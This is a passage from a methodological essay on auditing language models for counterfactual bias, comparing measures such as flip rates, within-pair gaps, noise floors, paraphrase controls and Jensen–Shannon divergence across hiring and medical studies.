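For the baker and the accountant, the distance was 0.13, and the baker's continuations were more positive. If one set of scores is the other shifted down by a fixed amount, W₁ equals that amount. W₁ also reflects differences that leave the average unchanged. If every continuation about the baker scored 0.5, while half of those about the accountant scored 0 and half scored 1, both averages would be 0.5 and their difference would be 0, but W₁ would be 0.5.

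Chance affects the result less when an audit compares distributions of replies instead of single replies. For the model that rates every CV 3 or 4 at random, the two distributions are identical, and only sampling error keeps the measured distance above zero. Comparing distributions requires many replies to each prompt.

Huang and colleagues define two versions of the measure. The individual version calculates the distance between every pair of occupations, countries or names within each sentence template, then averages the results. With 29 occupations, each of the ten templates has 406 pairs. The group version pools each group's continuations across all templates, measures the distance between that pool and the pool for all groups, and averages the distances over groups.

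The individual and group versions can give different results. Suppose continuations about women always score 0.8 in one template and 0.4 in another, while those about men always score 0.4 and 0.8. The individual version gives a distance of 0.4. The group version gives zero, because women and men have the same pool of scores. Both versions use absolute differences, but the group version combines scores across templates before comparing women with men, so opposite differences cancel. An auditor who wants to avoid this has to compare the groups separately within each template.

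Huang and colleagues also trained language models to reduce these distances. In a check with human raters, the distance between continuations about a designer and those about an accountant fell from 0.333 to 0.056. But the retrained models' continuations were less relevant to the prompt. In models trained on Wikipedia articles, the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation fell from 24.3% to between 2.0% and 11.9%, depending on the method and its strength. A model whose text did not depend on the occupation would have a distance of zero, but its text would be less relevant.

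### Decisions and several groups

For yes/no decisions, the counterfactual gap is the flip rate, because every absolute difference is either 0 or 1. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) used both forms to audit 18 language models. The models reviewed 3,000 real call transcripts and answered questions such as whether the agent had greeted the customer. The researchers, from the contact-centre software company Observe.AI, then changed details that should not affect the answer, including the agent's name, religion or style of speech.

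Flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Telling a model about an agent's past performance had a larger effect, with flip rates up to 16.4%. For confidence and coaching scores, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues report the average absolute difference instead. Explicit instructions to be fair made the models only modestly more consistent. Medical audits also use flip rates. *Instability Floors* (2026) reports them for six clinical decisions, including whether to admit a patient to intensive care, and compares them with a baseline for how often the model's decisions disagree anyway.

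When an audit covers more than two groups, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues average the flip rate over every possible pair of groups. This average can understate how often the decision depends on the group. Suppose a model's decision on every transcript is yes for seven groups and no for the eighth. The decisions differ in 7 of the 28 pairs, so the flip rate is 25%, even though the decision depends on the group in every case. An even split between four groups and four would give different decisions in 16 of the 28 pairs, or 57%, which is the highest flip rate possible with eight groups. With two groups, the maximum is 100%, so flip rates from audits with different numbers of groups are not directly comparable. Auditors can also report the share of items on which at least two groups get different decisions, which would be 100% in both eight-group examples.

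### Free text

Open-ended answers have no obvious score to subtract, and *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes measuring their consistency as an open problem. Some older benchmarks score each answer separately for sentiment or toxicity, but a name or group term repeated in the answer can change its score even if the rest of the text is the same. *SCOPE* (2026), a dataset of paired prompts, suggests several ways to compare the two answers, including their similarity, the difference in toxicity and any change of stance.

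In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025) describe CAFFE, a testing tool based on the similarity between a model's answers. They started from 1,508 stereotypes in an existing dataset and had GPT-4o mini turn each into pairs of prompts. One pair asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, and then of straight men. The model under test answers both prompts, and CAFFE calculates how similar the answers are. The pair fails if the similarity is below a threshold the tester chooses. One minus the similarity replaces the absolute difference, and the share of failed pairs replaces the flip rate.

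The fail rate depends heavily on how the tool measures similarity. Parziale and colleagues tried three measures on 10,858 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9. One was latent semantic analysis, which compares texts based on which words tend to occur together. GPT-4o mini failed 75% of pairs by this measure, Mistral-7B 89% and Llama-2 93%. Another measure used BERT, an older language model that converts each text into numbers representing its meaning. Every model failed fewer than 10% of pairs by that measure, on the same answers.

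Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis as the default, largely because it flagged the most pairs. But they had no independent record of which pairs were unfair, so a higher count is weak evidence that a measure is better. The measure may only be more sensitive to wording, which may vary each time a model answers. They acknowledge that some differences between answers are appropriate, as they may well be for questions about gay and straight men, and they leave the final judgement to a human tester.

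Similarity also does not show which group got the better answer, so an auditor cannot tell from a fail rate of 93% whether one group usually did better or the advantage switched from prompt to prompt.

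## The case for a control before calling a gap bias

In Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, GPT-5.4-mini changed its decision on 7.4% of CVs when the name changed. To interpret that figure, an auditor must know how many of those decisions would have changed anyway, through random variation or because the model reacts to any small edit. If a harmless edit changes 7% of decisions, the names may explain very little, but if it changes only 1%, they probably explain most of the changes. Researchers who take this view want auditors to report every gap next to a control, meaning the gap that appears when the auditor changes nothing, or changes only something that should not matter.

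### How large the noise floor is

Suppose a model's score for a CV is a fixed value plus random noise. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation t and independent from run to run, and the name has no effect. When the auditor subtracts one version's score from the other's, the fixed value drops out and leaves the difference between two noise terms. Their variances add, so the signed difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of t√2. The average absolute value of such a normal variable is √(2/π), about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The noise floor is therefore:

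expected gap = √(2/π) × t√2 = 2t/√π ≈ 1.13t

If the noise in a model's ratings is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point, the expected absolute gap within a pair is 0.56 points even when names make no difference. A model that rates every CV 3 or 4 at random has the same standard deviation, but its expected gap is 0.5 points because its noise is not normal. Adding items does not lower the expected gap, but averaging several runs of each version does.

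A real effect raises the expected gap above the floor by less than the effect's own size, because it enlarges some random differences and shrinks others. If name B lowers every rating by 0.2 points, the expected gap in this example rises only from 0.56 to 0.59. An auditor who subtracts the floor from the gap would estimate the effect at about 0.02 points, while the mean difference would be the full 0.2.

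*Instability Floors* derives an exact version of this result for yes/no decisions. Suppose the model answers yes with probability p to one version and q to the other. The chance that two runs of the first version disagree is 2p(1 − p), and for the second version it is 2q(1 − q). When the auditor runs each version once:

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (q − p)²

A flip rate at or below the floor is not evidence of fairness. Suppose a name raises the chance of a yes from 70% to 80%. The floors for the two versions are 42% and 32%, which average 37%, and the flip rate between versions is 38%. The ten-point effect therefore puts the flip rate only one point above the average floor. An auditor who measured the floor only on the first version would find the flip rate four points below it.

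The same paper measured floors for models acting as clinical agents, which made six yes/no decisions about each of 16 invented patients. When nothing changed between runs, Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for whether to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to urge caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range.

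How often a model's answers differ between repeated runs also depends on the settings. At temperature zero, three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer gave consistent answers, but the answers from a model on an outside company's servers still differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Taking a majority vote over five runs cut Claude Haiku's floor by 39%.

Because noise floors vary this much, an auditor can't safely use one from another study. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) applies a single noise baseline of 5% to 11 models in ten domains. Demographic changes flipped 2.2% of decisions on average and no more than 4.7% in any domain, and the paper concludes that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. Changes to authority, such as different credentials, flipped 5.8%. But the models ran at a temperature of 0.1 or lower, where the true floor may be well under 5%.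 Even if the floor were exactly 5%, that conclusion would not follow, because a real effect adds so little to a flip rate.

### Testing a gap against zero

Absolute differences cannot be negative, so their average is above zero if even one pair gets unequal scores. A significance test of whether the gap exceeds zero therefore tests whether the two versions in every pair get the same score. Almost any model that writes free text will fail that test, whatever the two versions contain.

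Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the absolute differences, as if it were Cohen's d, has the same flaw. If the signed differences are pure normal noise with standard deviation s, their absolute values have a mean of 0.80s and a standard deviation of √(1 − 2/π) × s, or 0.60s. The ratio is:

0.798s / 0.603s ≈ 1.32

The noise level cancels out, so the result is 1.32 whether the scores vary by a thousandth of a point or by ten points. This is far above the threshold for a "large" effect. With 100 items, the corresponding t statistic is about 13, which looks like overwhelming evidence. The auditor would get the same numbers from comparing each CV with itself.

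Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested for disparities using 80 scenarios, 20 each from hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each scenario stated a decision, and five models explained it to two people who differed only in a group signal, which gave 400 pairs of explanations. Veldanda scored the explanations on eight measures, including length, sentiment, hedging and reading level, and took the absolute difference within each pair. Veldanda then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median of these differences was above zero, and calculated d as their mean divided by their standard deviation.

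All eight measures were significant, with corrected p-values between about 10⁻⁶² and 10⁻⁶⁷, but these values are not evidence of bias. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. When no difference can be negative, that sum is at its maximum, and the p-value depends almost entirely on how many pairs differ at all. For 400 unequal pairs, the p-value is about 10⁻⁶⁷, whether the explanations differ by one word or by a hundred.

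The d values ran from 0.46 for length to 0.86 for reading level, which Veldanda describes as small to large. All are below the 1.32 that normal noise would produce, but this does not show that the differences were smaller than noise, because their distributions were strongly skewed. The mean difference in length was 29.9 words and the median was 13.5. For sentiment, the mean was 0.364 and the median was 0.078. With normal noise, the mean would be only 1.18 times the median. A few extreme pairs raise the standard deviation more than the mean, so this version of d can fall as the worst disparities grow.

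Some of the skew probably comes from pooling models whose answers vary by different amounts. The mean difference in answer length was 74.0 words for Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and 12.6 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. That could be a serious disparity, or Qwen3's answers could vary just as much when the name stays the same. Veldanda ran the models at temperature zero and reports no repeat runs or same-group comparisons that could show which.

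The study also reports signed differences, which are safer to test because random variation is equally likely to make them positive or negative. Four of the 25 comparisons were significant at the 5% level. Women received explanations 17.3 words longer than men, and Muslims received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christians. Explanations for racial minorities were 2.2 words shorter than those for White people, but this difference was not significant.

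Veldanda then told the two models with the largest disparities to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, sentiment or hedging. Veldanda suggests that these differences may come from the models' original training. General variability would explain the result equally well, since telling a model to ignore names cannot remove differences that names did not cause.

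### Choosing a harmless change

Running the same text twice is the simplest control, but it measures only random variation between runs. A paired audit also changes the wording, which affects models' answers too. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) put 200 stereotype statements to eight models. Answers were inconsistent 6.3% of the time across three identical requests and 10.5% of the time across three equivalent requests with different wording. A control based only on repeat runs would therefore underestimate how much answers vary without bias in an audit that edits the text.

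As a control, an auditor can swap one name for another from the same group. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) built this control into *Counter-GAP*, a test of whether models can work out whom a pronoun refers to. They collected 1,002 passages, mostly from fiction, each with two men, two women and an ambiguous "he" or "she". For each passage, they made one version in which the two men swapped names and the two women swapped names, and two versions in which the men became women and the women became men. A model is inconsistent on a pair of versions if it identifies the right person in one but not the other.

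| Model | Accuracy on male minus female pronouns (points) | Inconsistency within genders | Inconsistency across genders | Across minus within (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.59 | 15.97% | 20.76% | 4.79 |
| BERT-large | 0.50 | 10.28% | 12.57% | 2.30 |
| SpanBERT-base | 2.30 | 11.08% | 13.62% | 2.54 |
| SpanBERT-large | 1.85 | 6.04% | 7.53% | 1.50 |

About four-fifths of the inconsistency across genders also appeared when the genders stayed the same. Xie and colleagues use the remainder as their measure of bias. It was statistically significant for all four models, including BERT-large, whose difference in average accuracy was not significant. This fits their argument that opposite errors cancel in an average, and it shows that a gap can still reveal a group effect after the auditor subtracts a control.

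However, the control edit was smaller than the gender edit it was meant to match. The same-gender versions changed only names, while the cross-gender versions also changed pronouns and words such as "lady". If models react more to larger edits, part of the remaining inconsistency may come from the size of the edit rather than from gender.

A third option is to insert a word that carries no group signal. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) added "White", "Black" or "standing" at the same place in the same texts and averaged the results over five models. On one task, "Black" raised the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.102 and "White" raised it by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Subtracting the effect of "standing" made both racial effects slightly larger. An effect can therefore remain after subtracting a control, though a single word is a narrow sample of the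 changes that carry no group signal.

Controls of this kind also help with other measurements. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether models had seen through their disguised hiring, lending and triage lists. Given a forced choice, the models identified 70% of the disguised lists as fairness tests, but also 74% of control lists with no demographic contrast, so the 70% figure alone doesn't show that the disguise failed.

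### Gender swaps and matched paraphrases

Yang and colleagues use a control edit that matches the size of the group edit. They argue that replacing "he" with "she" always changes both the patient's gender and the text. Different ways of signalling the same gender can have different effects, so there is no single "effect of gender" to measure. But an auditor can measure whether the group edit changes the output more than a harmless edit of the same size.

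For each text, the researchers calculated the share of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads) that the group edit changed. GPT-5.2 then paraphrased the original, making up to 50 attempts to change nearly the same share. In one 58-token medical question, the gender swap changed one token, so the control also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly". Matching the shares matters because larger edits can flip a model's answer more often. When paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%.

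The flip rates of 14.9% for gender swaps and 14.1% for paraphrases come from the smaller of two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested it on 919 medical exam questions from MedQA, after removing those in which gender is clinically relevant. The two rates differ by only about seven questions (p = 0.27). The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, had rates of 7.4% and 6.0%, a significant difference (p = 0.038). Judged by gender swaps alone, the smaller model seemed twice as sensitive to gender, but only the larger one changed its answers significantly more often for gender swaps than for paraphrases.

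Yang and colleagues then returned to MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 patient cases, each with three yes/no questions about what to do next. Its creators had reported that changes of gender and writing style affected models more than they affected human experts. Yang and colleagues tested four edits (swapping gender, removing gender, adding uncertainty and adding colourful language) on two Llama 3.1 models with five measures, making 120 tests in total. Five were significant after correction, all for colourful language on the smaller model, so none of the 60 tests of gender edits was significant.

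They also compared the edits with repeat runs of the unchanged text, drawing ten answers each time. By that standard, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, including gender swaps on two questions for the 70B model. Only two of the 14 also exceeded the paraphrase control. The two tests use different statistics, and the paraphrase test is more demanding, so the stricter control may not account for the whole drop. Still, the drop suggests that repeat runs alone are not an adequate control.

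DiscrimEval is a set of decision scenarios that its creators used in 2023 to report discrimination by Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of the scenarios on the two Llama models and compared a 60-year-old White man with 14 profiles that differed in gender, race or age. Describing the person as Black raised the 70B model's log-odds of answering yes by 1.00 on average, enough to move a 50% chance to 73%. But none of the 14 comparisons differed significantly from the paraphrase control on either model.

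Despite this null result, the DiscrimEval results could still contain a consistent shift, because the tests compared the size of the changes and ignored their direction. Suppose name B lowers every score by 0.2 points, while a paraphrase moves each score by 0.5 points, up or down at random. The gap for the name is smaller than the gap for the paraphrase, so the control would seem to explain it, even though the name lowers the average score and the paraphrase changes cancel out on average.

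A test of direction did show a clear effect. Two Qwen3 models judged whether each of 4,472 short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, with p-values far below 10⁻²⁰. The practical effect was tiny. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so the shift was about 0.03 standard deviations, and gender swaps changed the answer only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did.

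The results on race were mostly negative. An earlier study had found racial differences in GPT-2's answers on Q-Pain, a set of cases about pain treatment. Yang and colleagues repeated it and found five significant differences among 28 comparisons of patient groups, but paraphrases produced 18. For four of the five, the matching paraphrase also had a significant effect. This is suggestive, but counting significant results does not test whether the racial effect was larger than the paraphrase effect.

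### Why probabilities reveal more than flips

The professors and nurses also show how much a flip rate can miss when a shift is too small to change the answer. Yang and colleagues prefer to compare the probabilities that the model gives each possible answer, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all possible answers. The result is 0 when the two versions have the same probabilities and 1 when they share no possible answers. In their example, the probability of "yes" drops from 0.95 to 0.85, which gives a divergence of about 0.02.

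The choice between flip rates and the divergence matters most when a model nearly always gives the same answer. On one MedPerturb question, Llama 3.1 8B said yes to 99 of 100 cases, so small edits could change almost none of its decisions. Yang and colleagues simulated effects of known size on the models' real probabilities. The divergence usually detected moderate effects, while tests on flip rates detected them only slightly more often than their false-alarm rate of about 5%. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for Qwen3-8B was no longer significant (p = 0.093), but the divergence was significant.

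Like the gap, the divergence cannot be negative, so testing it against zero would be just as meaningless. It also does not show the direction of a difference. It requires probabilities that many commercial models do not provide, though an auditor can estimate them by running each version many times.

To check that their method was not too strict to detect effects, Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B "Is this patient male?" before and after a gender swap. The answer changed in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age instead had no significant effect on four of the five measures and a borderline effect on the fifth. The method can therefore detect a very strong effect, but these results give little evidence about whether it can detect a weak one.

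### When the group label distorts the result

Many audits put group labels into fixed sentence templates. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* reworded templates from earlier work without changing their meaning and checked whether the measured bias changed. Averaging over many reworded templates can cancel out this sensitivity to wording, but a distortion that always shifts the measurement in the same direction is harder to remove.

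In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found what may be an example. They inserted racial labels into sentences such as "A [race] cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" and had models classify the sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. Across three sets of templates and many models, the models tended to rate sentences with the label "White" as too negative. On one set, most of the models they had trained for the task misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative significantly more often when the label was "White" than on average across groups.

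Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against White people. English writers often mention race when a person is not White and leave it out when the person is, an asymmetry linguists call markedness. "White president" is therefore a rarer phrase than "Black president", and the models may be reacting to the unusual phrase. This explanation remains a hypothesis because testing it properly would mean training a model from scratch on text that mentions everyone's race equally often.

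Repeat runs and paraphrases that keep the label would not remove such a distortion, which would also bias the mean difference. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing "a White CEO" with plain "a CEO" to show how much of the effect comes from mentioning race at all. They warn that the plain version is an imperfect baseline because it does not represent only White people.

### What controls can miss

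Paraphrasing a medical case, even slightly, can change how severe a symptom sounds or how reliable the patient seems, so a change in the model's answer may be justified. The control gap then includes some justified changes, which makes the threshold for calling a gap bias too high. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say it makes their tests conservative. A group effect larger than the control gap is therefore stronger evidence of bias, but a smaller one is harder to interpret.

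The medical samples were also small. If a gender swap and a paraphrase each change about 10% of 100 answers independently, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about four percentage points. After the correction for 12 tests, the rate for gender swaps would have to exceed the rate for paraphrases by about 11 points to be significant. A smaller effect could still matter to many patients, and measures based on probabilities have a better chance of detecting it.

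An audit can also state how large an effect it has ruled out. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* compared patients of four races and both sexes with a White man who had the same condition. In the larger study, the researchers used the same random seed for both patients in a pair where possible, which makes the model's random draws more alike and reduces chance differences. The noise floor came from repeat runs with different seeds, so the researchers also compared it with group pairs from different seeds. Otherwise the group flip rate could have looked low only because its pairs shared a seed.

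None of the 1,386 comparisons in that study was significant after correction. Equivalence tests showed that every average difference in pain ratings was within one point on a 0-to-10 scale, and 237 of 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases were within a quarter of a point. The opioid decision results were less precise. A smaller study in the same paper could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points, so the researchers describe the opioid results as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

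A more basic objection to requiring a control is that a person who loses an interview or a painkiller to an erratic model has been harmed, whether or not a paraphrase would have had the same effect. Nghiem and colleagues count such instability as a problem even when it favours neither group. Supporters of controls can accept this and still distinguish instability from bias, because the remedy depends on the cause. If a decision would also flip on a repeat run, a majority vote over several runs may help, but hiding the name will not. In the pain audit, the share of answers that gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the model and its settings. This variation was the largest source of unequal treatment, and an audit that looked only for group differences would have missed it.

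The noise may also differ between groups. In the pronoun test by Xie and colleagues, swapping names of the same gender made SpanBERT-base inconsistent on 12.2% of passages with a female pronoun and 10.0% of those with a male one. BERT-large showed no such difference, and the other two models showed smaller ones in the same direction. An audit that averaged both groups into a single noise floor would count all of this inconsistency as background variation, even if one group had more of it.

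## Whether the two numbers show how widespread a disparity is

An auditor who has ruled out noise still has to determine how many applicants a name affects. A model might mark down 40 CVs in 100 by one point each, or ten by four points each. The average loss is the same, but the remedy may differ. Someone can read the ten CVs and look for what they have in common, whereas a one-point deduction on 40 CVs may not be caused by anything specific to those CVs.

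Kondapally and colleagues write that Cohen's d cannot show whether a model treats pairs consistently or whether a subset of pairs produces a large effect, so they turn to the counterfactual gap. The gap mostly adds information about direction. A large paired d is better evidence that a disparity is widespread, but an auditor who wants to know how many pairs a name affects has to count them.

### Splitting the gap by direction

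The gap (G) is the sum of the contributions from pairs that favour version A and pairs that favour version B, while the mean difference (M) is A's contribution minus B's. A reader who has only M and G can therefore calculate A's contribution as (G + M)/2 and B's as (G − M)/2. If M is 0.1 points and G is 0.5, pairs that favour A contribute 0.3 points and pairs that favour B contribute 0.2. The mean is small because B's 0.2 points cancel most of A's 0.3.

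For yes/no decisions, these contributions are shares of pairs. For ratings, they are measured in points, so a contribution of 0.3 could come from 30 pairs in 100 that differ by one point or from 10 that differ by three points. Noise also adds about equally to both sides.

### Four audits of 100 pairs

In four hypothetical audits, a model rates 100 CVs once under each of two names, in whole points from 1 to 5. The ratings have no noise, and the standard deviation in paired d is calculated by dividing by the number of pairs, N, rather than N − 1.

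| Signed differences | M | G | Paired d | Unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pairs at +1, 60 equal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 40% |
| 10 pairs at +4, 90 equal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 66 pairs at +1, 34 at −1 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 100% |
| 50 pairs at +1, 50 at −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

One model treats 90 of 100 applicants equally and has a four-point difference, always in the same direction, for the other ten. Another treats none equally, with a one-point difference that favors one group in 66 cases and the other group in 34. The two models have almost the same paired d, but their average within-pair gaps are 0.40 and 1.00. Kondapally and colleagues are right that d alone would hide this difference.

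The gap does not distinguish an audit in which 40 of 100 pairs differ by one point from one in which ten of 100 differ by four. The gap and the mean difference are both 0.40 in each audit. Only paired d differs, because the standard deviation of the signed differences is 0.49 in the first audit and 1.20 in the second. A few very large differences spread the values out more than many small ones do.

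The average within-pair gap does not show how many pairs are unequal, because it equals the share of unequal pairs multiplied by the average size of their differences. With whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, unequal pairs differ by one to four points, so if the gap is G, the share of unequal pairs must lie between G/4 and G. A gap of 0.40 could mean that 40% of pairs differ by one point, that 10% differ by four points, or that the share is somewhere in between. On a scale from 0 to 100, the possible range is far wider.

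### What a large paired d rules out

A few extreme pairs can raise the mean difference, but they raise the standard deviation faster, which keeps paired d low. Cantelli's inequality puts a limit on this. For any set of values with standard deviation s and any positive distance k, the share of values at least k below the mean is at most s²/(s² + k²).

Suppose M is positive, so that version A does better on average, and set k equal to M. A signed difference at least M below the mean is zero or negative, which means that the pair is equal or favours B. At most s²/(s² + M²) of the pairs can be like that, and all the others favour A:

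share of pairs favouring A ≥ M²/(s² + M²) = d²/(1 + d²)

The minimum share of pairs that favour A is about 4% when d is 0.2, 20% when d is 0.5 and 39% when d is 0.8. A paired d of 0.8 therefore cannot come from a very small share of the pairs, however large their gaps are. The formula gives the exact share when all the pairs that favour A differ by the same amount and the rest are equal. It gives 40% for the 40 one-point differences in the table and 10% for the ten four-point differences.

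A small d alone does not show how widespread a disparity is. It is 0.20 if four pairs in 100 favour A by a point and the rest are equal, and also if 60 pairs favour A by a point and 40 favour B by a point. The average within-pair gap is 0.04 in the first audit and 1.00 in the second, so a reader with both numbers can tell the audits apart.

A reader who also has the standard deviation can do better still. Applying Cantelli's inequality to the absolute differences gives a minimum for the share of pairs that are unequal in either direction:

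share of unequal pairs ≥ G²/(s² + M²)

This formula gives the correct share for all four audits in the table because the unequal pairs within each audit all differ by the same amount. In a real audit it would give only a minimum, and noise would inflate that minimum. If a model's scores contain only normally distributed noise, G² is 2/π times s², and the formula gives a minimum of 64% unequal pairs. At least that share of pairs would indeed have unequal scores, even though the name had no effect on any of them.

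The minimum share of pairs that favour A includes pairs with trivially small differences. An auditor can exclude some of these by setting k to half of M. The result is the smallest possible share of pairs whose difference exceeds half the average, which is 14% for a d of 0.8.

A large paired d is evidence that an effect is consistent, but the effect may still be small. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 language models fill in a workplace questionnaire as if they were particular Lithuanian employees, then changed one fact about each employee. Changing the employee's role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations of the human answers, changing education by 0.33 and changing gender by only 0.06. They report the size of these shifts alongside paired d because the two measures can rank the three changes differently.

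None of this applies to pooled d, whose denominator comes mainly from variation between CVs. Two audits can have the same pooled d and the same average effect even if the name affects every CV in one audit and a tenth of the CVs in the other.

### Counting pairs and measuring concentration

Publishing the distribution of signed differences would show most directly how widespread a disparity is. For whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, the distribution consists of nine counts, one for each difference from −4 to +4. From those counts, readers can calculate M, G, d and the share of unequal pairs, and see whether a few large differences account for the result.

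An auditor can report the share of pairs that differ by more than a stated threshold, separately for each direction. The threshold might be one rating point, or the difference between an interview and a rejection. Choosing it before seeing the results prevents the auditor from picking whichever value gives the most striking share. Without a threshold, even tiny differences would count, so nearly every pair could differ if the model scores CVs to two decimal places.

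Counts of unequal pairs also depend on how many versions the auditor compares. In the test by Gan and colleagues, inconsistency rose from 10.5% with three equivalent wordings to 17.1% with five. Similarly, an audit that compares five names per CV will find more CVs with at least one change than one that compares three. A control needs as many versions as the audit, because a control with fewer would make the audit's count look too high.

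An auditor can also measure how concentrated a disparity is by calculating the share of the total gap that comes from the 10% of pairs with the largest absolute differences, and the gap that remains without those pairs.

| Signed differences | Pairs that differ by 2 points or more | Share of the gap from the top tenth | Gap without the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pairs at +1, 60 equal | 0% | 25% | 0.33 |
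| 10 pairs at +4, 90 equal | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| 66 pairs at +1, 34 at −1 | 0% | 10% | 1.00 |
| 50 pairs at +1, 50 at −1 | 0% | 10% | 1.00 |

If every pair differs by the same amount, the tenth of pairs with the largest differences contributes 10% of the gap. Normally distributed noise alone would raise that share to 26%, so a figure of about a quarter is not evidence of a distinct group of badly treated applicants. A gap that disappears when the most extreme pairs are removed may still matter, since each of those ten applicants could miss out on a job because of a four-point loss. An auditor who finds such a gap can examine those pairs first.

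Kline and colleagues measured how concentrated the gaps were among the 108 companies in their hiring experiment, after correcting for sampling error. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others women, so for gender they used the absolute size of each gap, and the top fifth accounted for 57% of the total. If the gender gaps had followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the top fifth would have accounted for about 44%. Most companies showed very little gender bias, and a small number were heavily biased in one direction or the other.

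### Using two rounds to remove noise

Noise distorts all of these measures, but an auditor can estimate how much of the variation between pairs is real by running the whole audit twice. Each observed difference is the true effect of the name on that CV plus noise:

round 1 difference = true effect + noise 1

round 2 difference = true effect + noise 2

Within each round, the variance of the differences is the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the noise. The covariance between the two rounds measures how much CVs with above-average differences in one round tend to have them in the other. If the noise is independent between rounds, it adds nothing to the covariance on average, so the covariance is an estimate of the variance of the true effects.

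Suppose the mean difference is 0.4 points, the variance within each round is 1.44 and the covariance between rounds is 0.36. Then only a quarter of the variance comes from variation in the true effects. The standard deviation is 1.2 for the observed differences and 0.6 for the true effects. Dividing the mean by 0.6 instead of 1.2 raises paired d from 0.33 to 0.67, and the minimum share of CVs on which the name favours A rises from 10% to 31%.

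Noise had made the effect look less consistent than it was. Apart from sampling error in the mean, a minimum based on the uncorrected d is still valid for the true effects, but it is lower than it needs to be. By contrast, noise makes the counterfactual gap too large.

The auditor can also use the two rounds to calculate a version of the gap that noise does not inflate. For each CV, the auditor multiplies the difference in round 2 by the sign of the difference in round 1. If the name has no effect, the sign from round 1 is unrelated to round 2 and the products average zero. If the effects are real, the products tend to be positive, even when some CVs favour A and others favour B. Their average tends to be somewhat below the true gap because noise sometimes gives the wrong sign in round 1.

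This works only if the rounds are independent. At temperature zero, a model may return nearly the same output twice, and every quirk of the exact wording would then add to the covariance as if it were a real effect. An auditor can reduce this problem by using different names from the same two groups in the second round, or by paraphrasing the CVs. An effect that recurs with new names is also more likely to reflect the group than one particular name.

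In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separated real variation from noise in tests of accuracy. Wang compared two models on the same question, whereas a paired audit compares two versions of a question on the same model, but the same algebra applies. The noise was usually larger than the real variation. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error due to real variation between questions was typically less than half the standard error due to random sampling of answers, so real variation made up less than a fifth of the variance in single-run differences. In a comparison of two closely related coding models during training, the ratio of these standard errors was about one to six, so real variation made up about 3% of the variance.

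How much of the variation is real depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, real variation was larger than noise at a temperature of 0.2 but smaller at 0.8. Total variation was similar at both temperatures, so an auditor could not have told from a single run how much of it was real. Wang warns that these results come only from tests with right and wrong answers, and results may differ for audits of ratings or free text.

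### How many employers discriminate

Economists have used repeated applications in this way to estimate how many employers discriminate. Kline and colleagues sent each job four pairs of applications, each with one Black and one White name. To keep noise from inflating the estimated variation in racial gaps across jobs, they took the covariance between the gap in the first two pairs and the gap in the last two. The true gaps had an estimated mean of 2.0 percentage points and a standard deviation of 7.1 points. After a small correction for sampling error in the mean, the formula implies that at least 7% of the jobs discriminated against Black applicants.

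Kline and colleagues derived the same formula differently. They assumed that some share of jobs had no gap and asked how small the share with a gap could be, given the mean and the variance. That share is smallest when every discriminating job has the same gap. They call the share of discriminating jobs "prevalence" and the average gap among them "severity". The mean is the product of the two, so an employer with a small average gap could have many mildly biased jobs or a few severely biased ones.

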